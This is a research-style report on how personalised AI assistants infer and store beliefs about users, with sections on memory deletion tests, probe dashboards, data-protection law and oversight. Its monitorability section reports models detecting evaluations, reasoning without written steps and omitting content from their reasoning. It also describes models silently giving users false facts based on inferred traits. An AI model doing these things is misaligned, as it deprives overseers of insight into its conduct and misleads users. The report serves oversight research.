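An answer can mention a detail from the user's life that has little effect on its advice. One participant in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The memory-based answer scheduled the work for noon, "since that's when you're typically most productive". The other answer suggested late morning or early afternoon, and the participant thought this answer was much better. The participant gave no reason, but the personal detail had barely changed the advice. That detail would still make the memory-based answer look better informed to a grader looking for signs of memory.

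Users can make a similar mistake about their own assistant. In what psychologists call the Barnum effect, people accept vague or flattering descriptions of themselves as accurate. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) applies this finding to AI. Participants found made-up predictions from an AI more valid and more personal when they were positive.

A feeling of familiarity may also grow without any memory. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with an assistant on five consecutive days. For some people the assistant had a memory of earlier conversations, for others it had a profile based on a survey, and for a control group it had neither. People rated the versions with a memory or a profile as much more personalised than the control, but not as more competent, useful or appropriate. Their sense of closeness to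 the assistant rose over the five days by about the same amount in all three groups.

On the first day, people in the memory group were less inclined to follow the advice than those in the control group, even though the assistant had nothing to remember yet. It had only received instructions on how to personalise, which may have changed its manner enough to put people off.

A user's statement that the assistant "really knows me" is therefore evidence about the user's experience. To find out how much of that feeling depends on correct information, a researcher could show people answers based on their own notes and answers based on a stranger's notes, with identifying details removed, and ask how well each fits. The answers should have similar lengths and layouts, because in the October study more headings and greater length were the two strongest predictors of which answer people preferred,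 ahead of anything to do with memory.

### What each level of access allows

With only prompts and outputs, a researcher can measure the model's general assumptions, compare answers with personalisation on and off, and test whether the product predicts users' choices better than a guess. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* shows that follow-up requests can separate competing explanations. If the assistant picks a quiet restaurant, asking for a hotel and then a concert venue helps show whether it is treating the user as someone who dislikes noise or someone who likes small restaurants. On a new account, the researcher can control all the information the assistant receives about the user. If three indirect cues together change its suggestions and none does so alone, the product as a whole has combined them, but the answering model may only have copied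 a conclusion that a background process wrote into the notes.

The researcher can settle that point with logs of the notes, provided the logs record the exact text the model received. The researcher can then run all four conditions of the audit, remove conclusions the user never stated, and test notes in groups. The strongest result would be that the answering model itself combines evidence about the user and applies it to new topics. That would be good evidence of a user model in the behavioural sense, but it wouldn't show whether the model forms a lasting picture of the person as it reads or works out each answer afresh from the notes.

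With access to activations, a tester can look for the representation, change it and measure how much of the notes' effect passes through it. There can still be too little data on some traits. Holmov and colleagues had to leave 6 of 44 attribute values out of their evaluation of Llama because too few conversations showed them, and an audit of 200 people would have the same problem with any uncommon trait. The findings also apply only to the model tested. If an open model has a user model when given someone's ChatGPT notes, ChatGPT may well have one too, but only OpenAI can test for it.

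## What the distinction changes for oversight

A user who wants an assistant to forget something needs to know where the assistant gets it. Deleting "prefers quiet restaurants" from the stored notes keeps the model from copying that line, but the model may infer the preference again from old conversations about earplugs and leaving a concert early. If the user is a famous novelist, the model may also have learned the preference in training, and the user can't change the model's weights from a settings page.

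### What deletion removes

ChatGPT has several controls for forgetting, and they do different things. The table follows OpenAI's current help page.

| What the user does | What goes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | Some future references to the information | The original source |
| Deletes a saved memory | That memory | Mentions in past chats; possibly logs of the memory, for up to 30 days |
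| Deletes a chat | That chat | Any separate saved memory that came from it |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | What ChatGPT remembered from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information in the summary | Past chats |

If someone turns memory off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may form new memories from the chats that remain. On an older help page, OpenAI tells users that they can fully remove something by deleting the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it. On the current page, OpenAI also tells them to remove the information from archived chats, files, connected apps and the memory summary, if it appears there.

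Both sets of instructions cover places where the information appears. A chat about earplugs doesn't mention restaurants, so a user following the instructions would have no reason to delete it. OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user has turned that setting off. Deleting a chat doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it.

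### A before-and-after deletion test

An outsider can measure what a deletion achieves by planting a preference in test accounts.

1. Open two accounts and hold the same scripted conversations in both. One conversation states that the user prefers quiet restaurants. Others mention only the office, the earplugs and the concert.
2. Once memories have formed, save the notes and the summary from each account.
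3. Ask for a place to eat 100 times in temporary chats that can use existing memories, so that the questions don't become new evidence about the user.
4. In one account, delete the note, then the chat that stated the preference, then the chats that only hinted at it. Leave the other account alone.
5. Repeat the questions right after the first deletion, and five weeks after each one, to allow for OpenAI's 30-day limits.
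6. Ask the same question on a new account for the baseline.

These invented figures show how many of 100 answers recommend a quiet restaurant:

| Stage | Account with deletions | Untouched account |
|---|---|---|
| Before any deletion | 90 | 90 |
| Right after deleting the note | 76 | 90 |
| Five weeks later, with every chat still there | 88 | 89 |
| After deleting any new note and the chat that stated the preference | 75 | 90 |
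| After deleting the chats that hinted at it | 56 | 89 |
| New account | 55 | |

The rise from 76 to 88 suggests that the product recovered the preference from the remaining chats. With the explicit statement gone as well, the share of the original effect that remains is:

(after deletion − new account) / (before deletion − new account) = (75 − 55) / (90 − 55) = 57%

Only the last deletion brings the account back to the general assumption. If the user is still recommended quiet restaurants after that, it doesn't mean the deletion failed, since a new user would be recommended them about as often.

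The test takes months, and OpenAI may well update the model in that time, but the untouched account would show the effect of an update. One pair of accounts is too few, because the background process may write different notes from the same conversations. The score should depend on which restaurant the assistant recommends, not on whether it mentions the preference, because the instruction "Don't mention this again" could remove every mention and leave the recommendation unchanged. The assistant's statement that it has forgotten is also weak evidence, because source reports depend so little on what is still in the context.

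Before anyone can remove knowledge from the weights, they have to find out what is there. Staufer (2025) points out in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that methods for making a model "unlearn" data assume that the data is already known. Staufer instead tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a true fact about a person than to false ones of the same kind, across several phrasings. The test set covers 243 properties, and Staufer applied it to 200 people and 15 models. Memorisation increased with a person's presence on the web and with the size of the model. Clearing the notes may therefore achieve very little for the novelist, whereas for most private users the remaining chats are a greater risk than the weights.

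### Showing users what the model assumes

A memory page lists or summarises notes, some of which contain conclusions, but it can't show an assumption that the model forms only while it answers. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built an early tool that tried to show such assumptions. Next to an ordinary chat window, it displayed the group's Llama 2 probe readings for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with confidence percentages. Every attribute started as "unknown". Users could also pin an attribute to a value, and the tool then changed the model's activations and regenerated the answer.

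Nineteen people tried a display of a chatbot's user model. They asked for an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan, using a plain chatbot for one task, the display for another, and the display with controls for the third. Eight were surprised that the chatbot had a user model or that it was so accurate. Five called it uncomfortable to see, and seven worried about privacy. Participants still wanted to see the user model, rating their desire to do so 6.1 out of 7 on average.

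Participants used the controls to discover things that a list of notes could not have shown them. One man asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to low, and got an eight-day trip. Three participants received longer or more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Almost half of the group found some kind of biased response. Most of them were students or researchers, though, and people with less technical experience might not think to experiment like this.

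*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test with 18 regular ChatGPT users and their own chat histories. The researchers' tool extracted facts from each person's messages, drew conclusions from those facts, and linked each conclusion to the messages behind it. Participants rated 215 conclusions. They had picked about half themselves, and the rest were those the tool scored as most sensitive. The tool was separate from ChatGPT, so its conclusions show what a language model could infer from the chats, not what ChatGPT had inferred.

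Participants considered 77% of the conclusions accurate and were mostly more curious than upset, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Their comfort averaged 1.7 out of 5 for conclusions that were both intrusive and surprising, and 3.2 for those that were intrusive but expected. That gap is a reason to tell people early what an assistant can work out, although the study didn't test whether a warning would have reduced their discomfort.

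The participants' objections call for different controls. In 22 cases the tool's conclusion was wrong, and people wanted to correct it. For example, the tool had taken a detail in a pasted job description as a fact about the person who pasted it. In 15 cases the conclusion was right but still unwelcome, and people wanted to restrict who could use it. A memory page with only a delete button serves neither purpose well.

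### When the display is wrong

The readings on any such display may be wrong. After six turns of conversation, Chen and colleagues' dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average, well below what the same kind of probe scored on role-played users. A display that always showed an adult woman with a college education would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 participants had a degree, at least 17 fell into the "adult" age group, and 11 were women. Over all turns, accuracy was lower for women (59%) than for men (70%).

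A dashboard reading that is wrong about the user can still help explain the assistant's responses. One male participant kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as a woman.

The developer should therefore check the readings against the model's revealed beliefs in conversations with real people. The readings should match those beliefs more often than a constant guess or a classifier given only the wording would. The developer should also check that the displayed percentages are accurate. For example, about 80% of readings shown with 80% confidence should match the revealed belief. It should report these figures separately for different groups of users.

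A dashboard's controls need to be tested separately from its readings. Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each attribute and steered the model towards opposite values, such as adolescent and older adult. They then asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the values. It succeeded for 93% to 100% of the questions when the steering used probes designed for control, and for 80% to 93% when it used probes designed for reading, even though the reading probes predicted the attributes slightly better. A dashboard that used the reading probes for both jobs would have given its users somewhat weaker control than the display suggested.

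Users can help with validation, but their approval is not enough. The Barnum effect may have raised the 77% in Monteiro and colleagues' study, and mixing in conclusions drawn from a stranger's history would show by how much. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for a model that predicts people's choices between films or in moral dilemmas. Participants see what the model infers from each choice ("You value Tradition Adherence") and can adjust it. They later rate the accuracy of two predictions about new choices, one from this model and one from a baseline. The comparison uses cases where the two predictions differ, because matching predictions can't show which model is better.

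### Testing with realistic users

A developer who tests an assistant from a blank account, or with a short invented biography, may miss behaviour that depends on who the user is or how long they have used the product. Zhong and colleagues found the largest shifts for a handful of real people, and an invented name would not have produced most of them. Long histories also matter because they contain contradictions, outdated facts and remarks about other people, which a generated biography tends to leave out.

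The invented user may also lead the model to suspect that it is being tested. In 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Nobody seems to have measured how much a tidy biography contributes to that suspicion, but a real history with the names changed should look more natural.

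A tester can separate identity from history by crossing them:

| | Invented history | Real history, used with consent |
|---|---|---|
| Invented name | The usual test | Effect of a long, untidy record |
| Real name | Effect of recognition | Both together |

A real name should come with the person's published e-mail address. Within the right-hand column, the tester should vary the length of the history, from one day to several months, and its form: full conversations, notes in the user's own words, or a summary that already contains conclusions. Three identities, four lengths and three forms make 36 versions of each request, or 3,600 runs at 100 runs per version. It therefore makes sense to test the extremes first and fill in the middle only where they differ.

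### Adaptation that leaves no written trace

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. Developers commonly have one model review another's actions and written reasoning, as AISI explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

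One such property is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网科技 reports that, without any written working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI team that included Pachocki expects the trend to continue. The team found that better pretraining improves reasoning without written steps, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over what it writes.

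These results apply fairly directly to user models, although the tests didn't concern beliefs about users. Guessing someone's income from a mention of boarding school takes much less work than solving a 40-minute maths problem, so a model doesn't need to write the guess down. Zhong and colleagues found that the latest Claude and GPT models already rarely mention the user in their reasoning.

When Chen and colleagues asked their model about transport to Hawaii, it suggested direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights. Someone who reads only the second answer sees an ordinary mistake about flights. Written reasoning such as "this user probably can't afford a direct flight" would have exposed the cause. Without it, the adaptation becomes visible only when someone compares the answers given to different users.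 The same is true when an assistant flatters a person because it assumes they want reassurance.

AISI considers monitoring still useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. Quiet adaptation to a user isn't hard to hide and doesn't require long reasoning, so it is one of the harder cases. A provider could rerun a sample of requests with the notes removed or swapped, and look for differences in facts, prices, level of detail and willingness to help. This test doesn't rely on what the model writes about itself. The provider could also use probes on the model's activations, which AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of its May 2026 report, lists as a source of evidence alongside written reasoning, actions and messages between systems. The full report draws on 25 expert interviews and warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed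 because developers don't routinely track many of the relevant properties. They could easily track the share of reasoning that mentions the user and compare it across model versions.

Some silent adaptation is fine. An assistant can leave out meat dishes for a vegetarian without saying so. Silent adaptation matters more when the user would object to the assumption, or when it changes something that should be the same for everybody, such as whether the assistant says a flight exists.

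### Access and erasure under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. A note reading "probably prefers quiet places" therefore counts as personal data even if the user never said so. Dash and colleagues found GDPR-defined personal data in 28% of ChatGPT's notes. They probably counted only particular kinds of information, because almost any note about an account holder meets the broad definition.

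The right of access (Article 15) also covers inferences, so a user can ask to see what a company has concluded about them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gives the results of a personalisation process as an example in its 2023 guidelines on access. The right to move data to another provider in a reusable format (Article 20) does not cover inferences.

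The right to erasure (Article 17) applies on certain grounds, such as when the user withdraws the consent on which the processing relied or the company no longer needs the data. It works well for stored notes, but less well for an inference that the model can make again from other data after the company erases it. Where a company relies on its legitimate interests, the right to object to profiling (Article 21) may work better because it applies to the processing itself.

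The law is much less settled for activations. A saved probe reading such as "female, 91%", attached to an account, is clearly personal data. The thousands of activation values the probe read arguably relate to the same person, but the service normally discards them after the answer or when a cache expires, so there may be nothing left to copy by the time an access request arrives. If a company does keep activations, it is unclear whether it would have to build probes to make them understandable to the user.

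Regulators have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model does not store personal data, so people's rights apply to its inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. That December, the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that its status depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data from the model or obtain it through queries. Tests like Staufer's could supply evidence on this for a particular person. Even a positive result would not settle what a company must do, because removing one person's facts from shared weights is far harder than deleting a row in a database.

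### The costs of closer inspection

Most methods that reveal a user model also create new sensitive data. A complete log of the model's input makes a second copy of the notes, connected e-mails and retrieved chats, which may remain after the user deletes the originals. A probe can create a new record, such as a guess at someone's religion. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data which indirectly reveals a person's sexual orientation falls under the GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive categories, so a company can't treat such readings as harmless just because they are inferences.

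Tools meant to protect users have the same difficulty. Dash and colleagues propose Attribution Shield, a system that must infer which sensitive memories a user's message might lead to before it can warn the user and suggest another wording.

Who has access to conclusions about a user matters as much as what the conclusions are. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study rated their comfort with the AI platform using the conclusions at 3.8 out of 5 on average, but only 2.6 for advertisers and 2.3 for outside services that act on the user's behalf. An outside auditor is a different sort of third party, which the study didn't cover. The researchers kept the conclusions inside the study's web application and collected only those that participants chose to share. An audit could similarly compute probe readings during the conversation, keep only totals for large groups, and delete the activations.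 The deletion test avoids much of the problem because its facts are invented. If it used a real person's secret, the tester would have to keep a copy to check whether the assistant had retained it.

Oversight could also discourage personalisation that people want. OpenAI gives the example of an underwater photographer who asks what to buy for automatic flash control. Without memory, ChatGPT gave a general checklist and left the compatibility checks to the user. With memory, it recommended one product based on the photographer's camera, housing and two flashes. The new system scored 75.1% for staying accurate over time, up from 52.2% a year earlier, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Such scores measure whether the assistant uses information correctly, but are weak evidence of whether people are better off. In the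 October 2026 study of ChatGPT users, participants didn't prefer the answers that used their memories.

The photographer's answer came from facts the user had supplied and could inspect, so a readable list of notes and a working delete button would address most of what could go wrong. The more intrusive methods are justified for guesses about a user's income, health or wish for reassurance, since the user can't find these guesses on any settings page and may never suspect them. A provider could routinely run the swap tests on invented accounts and use probes on real conversations, with the users' consent, only when those tests show a difference that the notes don't explain.
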